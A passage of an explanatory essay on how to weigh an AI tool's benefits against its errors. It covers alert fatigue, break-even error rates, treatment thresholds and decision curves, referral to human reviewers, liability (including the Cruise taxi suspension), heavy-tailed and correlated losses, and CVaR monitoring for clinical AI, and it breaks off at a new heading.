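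Researchers have measured how much physician time a confirmation step takes to prevent one error. *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) examined five emergency departments where clinicians had to wait 2.5 seconds and confirm the patient's identity before entering orders. According to NEJM Journal Watch, wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, and preventing each error took 1.5 hours of physician time. The step is therefore worthwhile if an average wrong-patient order does more harm than the loss of 1.5 hours of a physician's time. The study counted orders that clinicians cancelled and then re-entered for another patient, which are errors they had caught themselves. The step may also have prevented more dangerous errors that nobody noticed.

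More demanding checks can prevent more errors. In a randomized trial that Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes, a one-click identity check reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16%, while making clinicians re-enter the patient's initials, gender and age reduced them by 41%.

Delays can also hurt patients who need prompt treatment. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that can make it more dangerous. Doctors did not reorder the drug after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group, according to Penn Medicine. The university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had received a needed drug late, although none were harmed. The reported results don't show how many serious bleeds the alert prevented,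 so it is unclear whether it did more good than harm.

### Too many alerts

Adding a warning for every possible error can make people less likely to notice the warnings that matter. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, combined studies of drug-interaction alerts and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of them. Many overrides were reasonable, but the share that reviewers judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to more than 90% across studies.

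*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined how 112 primary care clinicians responded to reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient, but the number of patients they saw made no clear difference. If the extra reminders caused the drop, adding two per visit would cut acceptance roughly in half. A hospital that adds alerts about an AI tool's minor errors could therefore make clinicians more likely to dismiss alerts about its fatal ones. Removing repeats would be a good first step, since they made up about a quarter of the reminders in the study.

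Alert overload contributed to another Citigroup error in May 2022. A trader in London meant to enter a $58 million basket of shares but entered one worth $444 billion. The trading system produced 711 alerts in a single pop-up window that showed only 18 lines at a time, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). The trader overrode most of them without reading them all, which the system allowed. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order about 15 minutes later. The bank's New York desk already had a hard limit on the total value of an order, which would have blocked the whole basket without anyone having to read an alert.

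## Calculating whether the tool is worth using

An approver who has estimated all these quantities can put them into the net value formula. The tool in the running example provides $20 of benefit per use. At $1 million per death, its net value is 20 − 1.25 − 10 = $8.75 per use, after subtracting the costs of minor and fatal errors. If it made one fatal error in 40,000 uses instead of one in 100,000, fatal errors would cost $25 per use and the tool would lose $6.25 per use.

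### The break-even rate

Between these two rates is the break-even rate, at which the fatal errors cost exactly as much as the tool is otherwise worth:

Break-even rate = (B − O − cost of other errors) / [i × L + (1 − i) × R]

If oversight and repair cost nothing, the break-even rate is $18.75 / (0.5 × $2 million), or about 1 in 53,000. By the rule of three, it takes about 160,000 clean cases to show that the tool's rate is lower. At $10 million per death, the break-even rate falls to about 1 in 267,000, and showing that the tool's rate is below it would take about 800,000 clean cases.

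Most real tools also have oversight and repair costs. Suppose each caught error costs $10 to repair, which lowers the net value from $8.75 to $8.50 per use. Suppose the operator then spends $5 per use on more careful review, which cuts the share of errors that get through from 50% to 10%. Minor errors now cost $0.70 per use and fatal ones $2.00, so the net value rises to $12.30. The break-even rate for fatal errors becomes 1 in 14,000, and it takes only 42,000 cases without a fatal error to establish that the tool's rate is lower.

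Better review can therefore make up for some missing evidence about the tool, but only if the 10% figure is right. If the new reviewers let through half of the errors, the break-even rate is 1 in 74,000. An approver who relied on the 10% figure could then accept a tool that makes fatal errors at five times the break-even rate.

Requiring 160,000 clean cases is stricter than requiring a positive expected value. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, argue that a decision-maker should generally choose the option with the best expected result, even if its advantage is not statistically significant. A commuter would take a bus route that averages 30 minutes over one that averages 35. By that standard, fewer cases might be enough. If an evaluator starts out treating every possible error rate as equally likely, the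 expected error rate after n clean cases is about 1 in n, which would fall to the break-even rate after about 53,000 cases.

But a commuter who chooses the wrong bus loses five minutes and can switch the next day, while a hospital may take years to discover that it was wrong about a fatal error rate. The stricter standard makes sense when waiting does little harm. If patients are dying because they don't have the tool, waiting for 160,000 clean cases could cause more deaths than it prevents.

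### Which estimate matters most

The next table returns to the simple version of the example, with no oversight or repair costs, and changes one estimate at a time.

| Estimate | Value used | Plausible range | Net value across the range | Value at which net value is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit per use | $20 | $15 to $25 | $3.75 to $13.75 | $11.25 |
| Minor error rate | 5% | 2% to 10% | $9.50 to $7.50 | 40% |
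| Influence | 50% | 40% to 60% | $11.00 to $6.50 | 89% |
| Fatal errors per 100,000 uses | 1 | 0 to 3 | $18.75 to −$11.25 | 1.9 |
| Price of a death | $2 million | $2 million to $10 million | $8.75 to −$31.25 | $3.75 million |

The ranges for influence and fatal errors are roughly what an evaluator would get from 100 planted errors and 100,000 clean cases. The tool is worth using across the whole range in each of the first three rows, so another month spent measuring minor errors would not affect the decision. The fatal error rate and the price of a death can each reverse the decision, but more testing would narrow only the range for the error rate.

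Two estimates can also be slightly wrong in the same direction. The tool's net value is still $2.08 per use if the only change is a fatal error rate of one in 60,000 uses, and $6.50 if the only change is an influence of 60%. If both are true, the tool loses $1.50 per use. An approver should therefore test plausible combinations, especially of p, i and L, because the formula multiplies them.

The range for influence applies only while people review the output. If the operator removes the reviewers, influence rises to 100% and the tool loses $2.50 per use, unless removing them saves more than that in staff time.

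### When people make fatal errors too

So far, the $20 benefit has counted only saved staff time, which assumes that people never make fatal errors in these cases without the tool. Suppose they do. The worse version of the tool makes one fatal error in 40,000 uses, and people act on half of those errors, so it causes 1.25 deaths per 100,000 uses.

| Deaths per 100,000 cases without the tool | Benefit per use, including the cost of those deaths | Net value per use | Price of a death above which the tool is not worth using |
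|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 | −$6.25 | $1.5 million |
| 1 | $40 | $13.75 | $7.5 million |
| 2 | $60 | $33.75 | None |

If people working alone would cause one death per 100,000 cases, a tool that looked like a clear loss is worth using if each death is valued at $2 million. It still causes one extra death per 400,000 uses in exchange for saved time, and some approvers would refuse that trade. If people alone would cause two deaths per 100,000 cases, the tool saves both time and lives, so it is worth using whatever value is placed on a death.

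A tool that seems worth using can also turn out not to be. Suppose a vendor claims a benefit of $20 per use, $12 of which comes from preventing fatal errors at the rate they occur in an overworked clinic. A hospital whose own doctors almost never make those errors would get only $8 of benefit per use. Even with the safer version of the tool, which makes one fatal error in 100,000 uses, the hospital would then have a net loss of $3.25 per use.

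Fatal errors by people are as hard to count as fatal errors by AI. A trial would need about 4.5 million cases with the tool and another 4.5 million without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1.25 and 2 deaths per 100,000. In practice, an approver will have to estimate both rates indirectly, from near misses, audits and tests on high-risk cases. It would be unfair to demand 160,000 clean cases from the tool while assuming that doctors make no fatal errors.

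### How likely a disease must be before treating it

Many tools report a probability, such as a 7% chance of sepsis, and someone must decide whether that is high enough to act on. The number of errors a tool causes depends partly on this decision. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study from Burkina Faso, credits the physicians Pauker and Kassirer with introducing the idea of a treatment threshold to medicine in 1975.

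Suppose missing a disease does K times as much harm as treating a healthy person. If the probability of disease is P, withholding treatment has an expected cost of P × K, and treating has an expected cost of 1 − P. The two are equal when

P = 1 / (1 + K)

If a missed disease is 19 times as bad as a needless treatment, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If 100 patients have exactly this risk, treating them all leads to 95 needless treatments, while treating none leads to five missed cases, which together are just as bad. A doctor should therefore treat the patient with a 7% chance of sepsis, although the patient probably doesn't have it. A threshold of 50% would make sense only if the two errors were equally bad.

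K depends on how well the treatment works as well as how dangerous the disease is. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of users. A patient needs at least a 10% risk of a heart attack to benefit, because the drug would lower that risk by one percentage point, which matches the risk of the side effect. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5%.

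The tool's probabilities also have to be accurate. If a programming mistake divided every probability by ten, the tool would still rank patients in the right order, so its score on a measure based on ranking would not change. But a man with a 40% risk of cancer would be told his risk was 4%, and he might decline a biopsy he needed.

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of testing first. They derived a lower threshold, below which the doctor should neither test nor treat, and an upper one, above which the doctor should treat without testing. A test is worth doing only between the two, where the result could change the decision and the expected improvement is worth the test's risks. The same reasoning applies to an AI tool that acts as a test. If a doctor would treat a patient whatever the tool reported, using it on that patient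 adds cost without benefit.

### Decision curve analysis

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, used the treatment threshold to score prediction tools. If t is the threshold and n the number of patients, the score is

Net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

The last factor weights one kind of error against the other. At a threshold of 10%, it is 1/9, so nine needless interventions cancel out the benefit of finding one case of disease. Evaluators calculate the score at a range of thresholds, plot the results as a curve, and compare that curve with the results of intervening on everyone and on nobody, since neither requires a tool.

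Vickers and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented test for men who have a raised PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. Ten percent of the men have a high-grade cancer that needs early treatment. The test finds 40% of these cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. For every 1,000 men, it leads to 40 useful biopsies and 90 needless ones. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 men at three thresholds.

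| Threshold | A missed cancer is as bad as | Use the test | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 needless biopsies | 35 | 53 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 needless biopsies | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 needless biopsies | 18 | −125 | 0 |

At a threshold of 10%, using the test is as good as finding 30 cancers with no needless biopsies. At 5%, it is better to biopsy everyone, because the test misses 60 cancers. The two strategies are equally good at a threshold of about 6.9%. Choosing by accuracy would mean biopsying nobody, which is much worse than either strategy, because assuming that nobody has cancer is right for 90% of the men and the test is right for only 85%.

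*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) compares 32 performance measures and recommends always reporting a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit with decision curve analysis. This is good advice for tools whose errors are all roughly equally serious. However, *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* (Quintana, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) points out that the net benefit formula assumes every true positive brings the same expected benefit and every false positive the same expected harm.

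This assumption can hide a rare fatal error. Suppose one cancer tool has a net benefit of 30 per 1,000 men and another has 28. For one man in 10,000, the first tool overlooks a bleeding disorder in his record and recommends a biopsy that kills him. The standard formula counts his death as one more needless biopsy, or a ninth of a missed cancer. If the death is as bad as 30 missed cancers, the first tool's net benefit falls to 27 and the second tool is better. A study of 1,000 men would have a 90% chance of including no such death.

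Quintana and colleagues extend the method to diseases with several grades of severity, weighting each grade by its clinical importance. They applied it to models that estimate dehydration in patients in Bangladesh, and the models did better than World Health Organization criteria. The extension helps when missing a severe case is worse than missing a moderate one. It doesn't add a category for treatments that kill, so an evaluator still has to calculate the harm from those errors separately, as in the net value formula.

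### Referring cases to a human

A tool can also leave some decisions to a person. *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models* (Sayin, Yang and colleagues) argues that ranking such tools by accuracy implicitly gives wrong answers no penalty. Suppose one model answers every question and gets 90% right, while another gets 80% right and 2% wrong and refers the remaining 18% to a person. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer or a referral scores 0, the first model averages 0.90 points per question and the second 0.80. If a wrong answer instead loses 9 points, the first averages 0 and the second 0.62.

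Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for when a system should decline to decide. In its simplest form, the rule is to refer a case when the expected loss from deciding it automatically exceeds the loss from referring it.

A lender might earn $600 on a loan the customer repays, lose $5,000 on a default and pay $40 for a human review. An AI tool estimates each applicant's risk of default, d. Without review, the expected profit from approving a loan is 600 × (1 − d) − 5,000 × d, which is positive if d is below 10.7%.

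A perfect reviewer would approve every good loan and refuse every bad one, so referring a case is worth 600 × (1 − d) − 40. This beats automatic approval when the expected default loss is more than $40, or d > 0.8%. It beats automatic refusal as long as the expected profit from finding a good loan is more than $40, or d < 93.3%. The lender should refer everyone in between. Real reviewers are less reliable, and the range shrinks quickly:

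| Reviewer | Approve automatically | Refer | Refuse automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 10.7% | Never | Above 10.7% |
| Perfect | Below 0.8% | 0.8% to 93.3% | Above 93.3% |
| Catches half the defaults, approves every good loan | Below 1.6% | 1.6% to 18.1% | Above 18.1% |
| Catches half the defaults, refuses a tenth of good loans | Below 3.9% | 3.9% to 16.4% | Above 16.4% |

A reviewer who approves every good loan but catches less than about 7.5% of the defaults isn't worth $40 on any application. A lender should measure the catch rate while reviewers can see the AI's estimate, because automation bias could push the rate below that level.

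When there are too few reviewers, the lender should send them the cases with the largest expected saving, which may not be the ones the tool is least sure about. A perfect reviewer saves an average of $460 on a $5,000 loan with a 10% risk of default. If a default on a $500,000 loan loses the whole amount, the same reviewer saves an average of $9,960, even when the risk is only 2%.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tests referral rules on a model that predicts when the Columbia River is warm enough to harm salmon. In its main scenario, missing a warm day costs 100 units, a false alarm costs 3 and a review costs 1. If the reviewer is always right, the model should refer a "safe" prediction when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and a "warm" prediction when that chance exceeds 33%. Medical and financial tools with similarly unequal error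 costs also need a separate limit for each type of prediction.

A rule based on the model's own confidence referred 31% of days and cost 0.416 units per day, compared with 0.596 for a fully automatic rule. A more elaborate method was slightly better at identifying likely errors, but it referred 44% of days and cost 0.567. A lender or hospital could therefore start with the simple rule, provided the tool's confidence is well calibrated, which it may not be for unfamiliar cases. When Yu and colleagues applied their system to ten other river stations, its check for unfamiliar data flagged every case for human review. Reviewing every case had the lowest cost at eight of the stations, but only if the reviewers made no mistakes and there were enough of them.

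The guarantees that some referral methods offer may not cover the errors that matter most. Conformal prediction gives each case a set of possible answers that includes the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. If the set contains exactly one answer, the system acts on it, and otherwise it refers the case. In one dataset used in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026), only 0.17% of card transactions are fraudulent. A system that labelled every transaction legitimate would be right 99.83% of the time and catch no fraud.

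Across 15 datasets, Singh and colleagues found that the standard method sometimes included the right answer for less than 1% of the rare cases. Setting a separate limit for each class raised this share by an average of 61.7 percentage points. The fix needs known examples of the rare class, at least 99 of them for a useful 99% guarantee, so a hospital cannot apply it to a fatal error it has never seen.

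Singh and colleagues also calculate the most a review can cost before referral stops being worthwhile. They divide the reduction in expected error costs per case by the share of cases referred. If referring 5% of transactions reduces error costs by an average of $3 per transaction, each review is worth up to $60.

### Whose losses count

The loan thresholds above include only the lender's gains and losses. Suppose a refusal also costs an applicant who would have repaid $900, and a borrower who defaults ends up $2,000 worse off than if the lender had refused the loan. The cut-off without review then rises from 10.7% to 1,500 / 8,500, or 17.6%. A lender that considers only its own profit would refuse applicants whose default risk is between 10.7% and 17.6%, although lending to them does more good than harm overall.

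Lehner and Yeo's radiology example shows a similar conflict in medicine. Lehner and Yeo assign points to each result:

| Result | Points | Patients per 1,000 without AI | Patients per 1,000 with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found | 2 | 145 | 160 |
| Cancer missed | −10 | 55 | 40 |
| False alarm | −1 | 180 | 160 |
| Correct all-clear | 1 | 620 | 640 |
| Average points per patient | | 0.18 | 0.40 |

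The calculation then includes credit and blame. The clinic loses another 30 points for an AI-caused miss if a review finds that the clinician would have spotted the cancer alone. The AI causes ten such misses per 1,000 patients, and reviews identify 80% of them, so the clinic loses 240 points. The AI also finds 25 cancers that clinicians would have missed, each worth 5 points of credit if identified. But clinics rarely investigate correct diagnoses, so only 1% of these successes are identified, which adds an average of 1.25 points per 1,000 patients. After small adjustments for false alarms that the AI caused or prevented, credit and blame lower the clinic's result by about 0.25 points per patient, from 0.40 to 0.15, which is below the 0.18 it had without AI.

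The clinic's decision depends on these invented numbers. If blame for a miss subtracted 26 points instead of 30, the clinic would be slightly better off with the AI. If the clinic discovered 80% of the AI's successes as well as 80% of its failures, the result would be 0.25. A clinic could look for those successes by having a second clinician read a sample of scans without AI. The 10 points for a missed cancer partly reflect the cost of malpractice claims, so the points for outcomes don't measure only patients' welfare.

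People also tend to overestimate how many misses the AI caused. Once reviewers know where a tumour is, it looks obvious, and they may wrongly conclude that the clinician would have found it alone. Lehner and Yeo cite a malpractice case that didn't involve AI, in which the defence argued that the radiologist could have made the correct reading only with hindsight. The plaintiff won more than $800,000.

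Changing how clinicians use the AI can remove most of the blame. In one of Lehner and Yeo's simulations, clinicians accept every result the AI is confident about and read the other scans themselves. When the AI and the clinicians often disagree, outcomes improve by 0.078 points per patient, but blame leaves the clinic much worse off overall. In another version, clinicians accept only confident findings of cancer and read the rest themselves, so the AI never clears a patient alone. Outcomes still improve by 0.066 points, and the clinic faces almost no blame. However, clinicians must read more scans, and the simulation doesn't count their time.

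### Blame and liability

One argument for including blame in the decision is that blame has practical consequences. A clinic that loses a lawsuit pays legal fees and perhaps higher insurance premiums, and patients who stop trusting it may avoid treatment. Liability also gives the people who choose and build a tool a reason to make it safer.

The argument against giving full weight to blame is that it may lead approvers to reject tools that save lives. People blame a tool for the harm they can see. A patient may sue if the AI misses their cancer, but may never know if it finds one that a clinician alone would have missed.

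Lehner and Yeo consider the withdrawal of Cruise's self-driving taxis an example of blame outweighing a net benefit. In September 2023, Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, reported that its cars were primarily at fault in 94% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company took its taxis off the road everywhere. About a year later, General Motors stopped funding the service.

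If Cruise's figures were right, the passengers who went back to human drivers were probably less safe. One crash is weak evidence about the overall injury rate, but this one revealed a fault that every car with the same software could repeat, which is a good reason to stop the cars until engineers fix it. The regulator also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, so the crash alone does not explain the suspension. Withholding information about accidents makes a company's safety statistics harder to trust.

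The effect of liability depends on who bears it and how they respond. A US federal rule from 2024 bars healthcare providers that receive federal funds from using clinical algorithms in ways that discriminate against protected groups. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) models an AI tool that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group. The physician is liable if the tool leads to the wrong treatment for a patient in that group. As liability rises from a low level, the physician uses the tool less for these patients. At higher levels, the developer responds by making the tool more accurate for them, and the physician uses it more again.

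In this model, moderate liability can therefore deprive patients of a helpful tool without giving the developer enough reason to improve it. Requiring equal accuracy isn't always a solution, because the developer may achieve it mostly by making the tool worse for the other group. Luan and colleagues' results are theoretical and leave out malpractice claims. The rule was still in force in October 2026, but federal agencies are under an executive order to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects.

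*AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in November 2026, the American Medical Association argued that developers, hospitals, and physicians have distinct duties to prevent harm from clinical AI. The association objected to treating physicians as the last safeguard when they don't control much of how a tool is built or deployed. It represents physicians, who would benefit from this arrangement, but the argument is reasonable. A physician can check a recommendation, but only the developer can retrain the model, and the hospital decides how much time the physician has for checking.

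An approver should calculate the net value first for everyone affected, then for the institution alone. If the tool helps patients but the clinic would lose by using it, the parties can try to change who pays. In Lehner and Yeo's example, the clinic would be slightly better off with the AI than without it if the developer agreed to cover an eighth of the cost of blame for AI-caused misses.

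## When the average loss is a poor guide

The net value formula relies on the average loss from a tool's errors. The average is a good guide when there are many errors, each is small compared with the total, and one error doesn't make others more likely. It is a much worse guide when a few extreme losses make up most of the total, when many errors happen at once, when a single loss can close the firm, or when nobody knows the probabilities well.

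### Heavy tails

Suppose most of a payment tool's errors cost $1,000, but one in 1,000 costs $10 million. The true average is about $11,000 per error. If a bank has recorded 200 errors, there is an 82% chance that none of them was the extreme loss, and the recorded average is then $1,000. If one of the 200 was the extreme loss, the recorded average is about $51,000. The bank's estimate will be badly wrong either way, and it will usually be too low.

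Losses like these have a heavy tail. Statisticians often describe such a tail with a power law:

P(loss > x) = (m / x)^α

Here m is the smallest loss counted, and the tail index α describes how quickly larger losses become rarer. If α is 2, losses above $10 million are 100 times as rare as losses above $1 million. If α is 1, they are only ten times as rare, so each tenfold range of loss sizes adds the same amount to the average. Because the formula sets no upper limit on losses, the average is then infinite, as it is for any α below 1. When the average is infinite, the average of past losses never settles on a stable value, however many losses a bank records.

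Banks' operational losses come from fraud, failed systems, human mistakes and lawsuits. They are probably the best available comparison for the financial losses an AI tool could cause, although most of the data predates today's tools. *The Modelling of Operational Risk* (Moscadelli, 2004) analysed about 47,000 such losses from 89 banks. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) reports that the tail indices for the eight lines of business in that study ranged from 0.7 to 1.2, with six below 1, and cites estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. *Heavy-tailed distributional model for operational losses* (Giacometti, Rachev and colleagues, 2007) also found a tail index below 1.

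In *A Tale of Tails*, Dutta and Perry (2006) found that estimates of extreme losses depended heavily on the statistical model used. They studied seven American financial institutions with at least 1,000 recorded losses each. A standard extreme-value model, fitted to the largest losses, implied an infinite average loss for more than half of the institutions. For three of them, the estimated capital needed to cover all but the worst year in 1,000 exceeded their total assets. The more flexible g-and-h distribution fitted the losses of all seven and gave a median capital requirement of 0.79% of assets.

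Dutta and Perry point to simulations in which the extreme-value method overestimated how heavy the tail was, even in fairly large samples. They also cite *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006), which warns that contaminated data can produce a false infinite average. But Dutta and Perry judged models partly by whether the capital estimate was realistic, which they defined as less than 3% of assets. Their conclusions were the same with a limit of 10%, although a model that correctly estimated that a bank could lose a fifth of its assets would fail either test.

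No bank can lose more money than exists, so the true average must be finite. Chen and Wang accept this but defend infinite-mean models because they often fit the recorded losses better. Even a finite average can be nearly impossible to estimate from records. Suppose α is 1, the smallest loss is $10,000 and no loss can exceed $10 billion. The average is then about $148,000, although half of all losses are below $20,000. Losses above $100 million contribute 38% of that average, but only one loss in 10,000 is that large. There is a 90% chance that a bank with 1,000 recorded losses has no loss that large in its records. An approver should therefore assume that the average of past financial losses underestimates the true average, unless something limits how large a loss can be.

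### Correlated errors

Suppose 1,000 clinics use a tool, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. On average, ten clinics have a failure each year. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is about three, and more than 20 failures in a year would be very unusual. If every clinic runs the same software and a single flaw causes all the failures, all 1,000 clinics have a failure in one year out of 100, and none do in the other 99. The average is still ten, but the standard deviation is about 99.

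Most real cases are somewhere in between. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, write the variance of the average result across N users as

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance for one user and ρ is the average correlation between two users. The first part shrinks as the number of users grows, but the second part does not. In the clinic example, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation of the yearly total from three failures to 32.

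Buying models from several companies may not reduce errors much. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each model's trades not explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value. The variance of this part was 0.021 for a single model, and no amount of mixing models could bring it below 0.010. More capable models were more strongly correlated, and sharing a provider made no clear difference. Seven models are a small sample, though, and the unexplained part of a trade isn't necessarily a mistake.

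*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined wrong answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models from different companies also shared many errors.

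Correlated errors can also fall repeatedly on the same people. An applicant whom one bank wrongly refuses can normally try another, but *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that this option protects people much less when the banks' models make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring, with 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen independently and at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so the difference isn't entirely due to error.

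Correlation can also make each failure more harmful. A regional hospital could take patients from ten clinics whose software had failed, but not from 1,000 in the same week. *Bayesian Extreme Value Theory with Hawkes-AR-Gumbel Dependence for Extreme CVaR Estimation* (2026) notes that crises increase both the number and size of losses, so the standard bank model, which treats them as independent, underestimates losses in the worst years. One advantage of a shared flaw is that the first clinic to discover it can warn all the others.

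### Losses that close the firm

A hypothetical firm has $10 million in capital and earns $200,000 a month. A trading tool would earn it another $200,000 in 99 months out of 100, but in the remaining month it would lose all the capital and close the firm. The tool's expected gain is about $98,000 a month, and adding that up over ten years suggests a gain of almost $12 million.

But a closed firm earns nothing in later months, from the tool or from its ordinary business, and the firm has only a 30% chance of surviving ten years with the tool. If the owners withdraw the profits each month, the firm earns $24 million over ten years without the tool and an average of $20.7 million with it, after subtracting any lost capital. The tool therefore costs the firm about $3.3 million on average. An evaluator can correct the calculation by including the firm's lost future profits in L.

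A strategy can also ruin most of its users even if no single loss wipes them out. Suppose an AI adviser stakes an investor's entire savings each year on a strategy that is equally likely to gain 60% or lose 50%. The average gain is 5% a year, but one good year and one bad year leave the investor down 20%. After 20 years, ten good and ten bad, $100,000 has shrunk to about $10,700. The average across all outcomes is about $265,000, because a few lucky investors become very rich. If the adviser stakes only a fifth of the savings each year, the same ten good and ten bad years leave the investor with about $108,000.

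In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli proposed valuing money by its logarithm, which makes halving a fortune as bad as doubling it is good. By that standard, the investor should reject the first plan and accept the second. Chen and Wang describe how Bernoulli used the idea to explain why few people would pay even $20 to play a lottery with an infinite average payoff, a puzzle known as the St. Petersburg paradox.

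This reasoning applies to a firm or an investor with limited capital, but not directly to a health service. A death is final for the patient, but the service can go on using the tool to help others. However, a death may threaten a small clinic's survival, for example if the resulting lawsuit costs more than its insurance covers.

### Uncertain probabilities

Suppose a bank's model puts the chance of a ruinous trading error at one in a million per year. The bank is 90% sure that the model is right, but if the model is wrong, the chance could be one in 1,000. The weighted average of the two is about one in 10,000, or 100 times the model's figure. If the bank improved the model and its estimate fell to one in two million, the weighted average would fall by less than half a percent. The bank would learn much more by investigating how the model could be wrong.

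Operational-loss models show how large this uncertainty can be. For losses that follow a power law, Dutta and Perry give an approximate formula for the capital needed to cover all but the worst year in 1,000:

Capital = τ × (1,000 × N)^(1/α)

where N is the number of losses above a threshold τ. The table uses an imaginary bank with 50 losses above $100,000 each year.

| Tail index (α) | Capital needed |
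|---|---|
| 1.25 | $574 million |
| 1 | $5 billion |
| 0.8 | $75 billion |

A few dozen large losses are too few to tell reliably which of these values of α is right. Dutta and Perry reject the estimates that this method gives for real banks, but they found vast differences even between models that passed statistical tests. Most losses in the data are ordinary, so a model can pass by fitting those and still be wrong about the extremes. Resampling past losses gave a median capital requirement of 0.27% of assets, about a third of the g-and-h figure, because it assumes that no future loss will exceed the largest past one.

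*Bank capital for operational risk* also reports that small changes in the data can greatly change these models' results. In 2016, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, proposed that banks stop using their own models to set this part of their required capital. According to Euromoney's *What is operational risk and how was it addressed?*, the committee objected to the models' complexity and the difficulty of comparing their results. The replacement is a formula based on a bank's financial statements and past losses. Similarly, an approver who doesn't trust any estimate of the tail can cap losses at a level the organization would survive whichever model was right.

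### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Finance has two common measures of how bad the worst outcomes are. The 99% value at risk is the loss that a firm exceeds no more than 1% of the time. The 99% conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. The table compares two imaginary payment tools over 1,000 typical working days.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
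| Days with a $10,000 loss | 100 | 50 |
| Days with a $500,000 loss | 0 | 1 |
| Average loss per day | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 99% value at risk | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 99% CVaR | $10,000 | $59,000 |

Tool B's worst 1% consists of ten days, one with a $500,000 loss and nine with $10,000 losses, for an average loss of $59,000. Value at risk does not reflect the $500,000 loss because it marks only where the worst 1% begins. A firm with $300,000 in capital might use tool A for decades, but tool B would produce a loss large enough to bankrupt it about once every four years.

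CVaR is hard to estimate when severe losses are rare. A firm that watched tool B for 1,000 days would have a 37% chance of never seeing the $500,000 loss, in which case it would calculate a CVaR of $10,000. CVaR is useful for comparing known risks, but it cannot account for a type of loss that is missing from the data. If losses follow a power law with α of 1 or less and no upper limit, the true CVaR is infinite.

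### The proposal for clinical AI

In *Beyond P-Values*, Chakraborty (2026) proposed using these measures to monitor clinical AI systems that keep learning after hospitals start using them. For example, an intensive care model that predicts deaths may do well on average but be badly wrong for a few patients with unusual combinations of illnesses. Those predictions could affect whether doctors continue treatment. Chakraborty would measure the average harm in the worst 5% of failures and set a limit on it.

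The proposal also uses regret, which is the total difference between the results of the tool's recommendations and the results of the best decisions in hindsight. Measuring regret could reveal the harm from a cancer tool that repeatedly recommends waiting a little longer, even if each recommendation seems reasonable at the time.

Chakraborty illustrates the approach by simulating a model over 12 months as the disease gradually becomes more or less common. The model's ability to rank patients by risk stays about the same, with a score near 0.83, but the average error in its probabilities rises from 0.02 to 0.12 and its 95% CVaR rises from 0.08 to 0.28. Both exceed their safety limits by month 6, so checking the average error alone would have caught the problem.

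To calculate CVaR, a hospital would need a continuous record of predictions and outcomes, long follow-up of patients, and an agreed scale for how harmful each outcome is. Chakraborty acknowledges that clinical outcomes are often sparse or incomplete and that nobody has yet tested the framework in real use. Even with perfect records, a tool that made one fatal error in 50,000 uses would have only an 18% chance of making one in a month with 10,000 uses, so in most months CVaR would not reflect the danger. It is better suited to uncommon failures that still happen often enough to measure.

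### Whether AI-caused deaths should count for more

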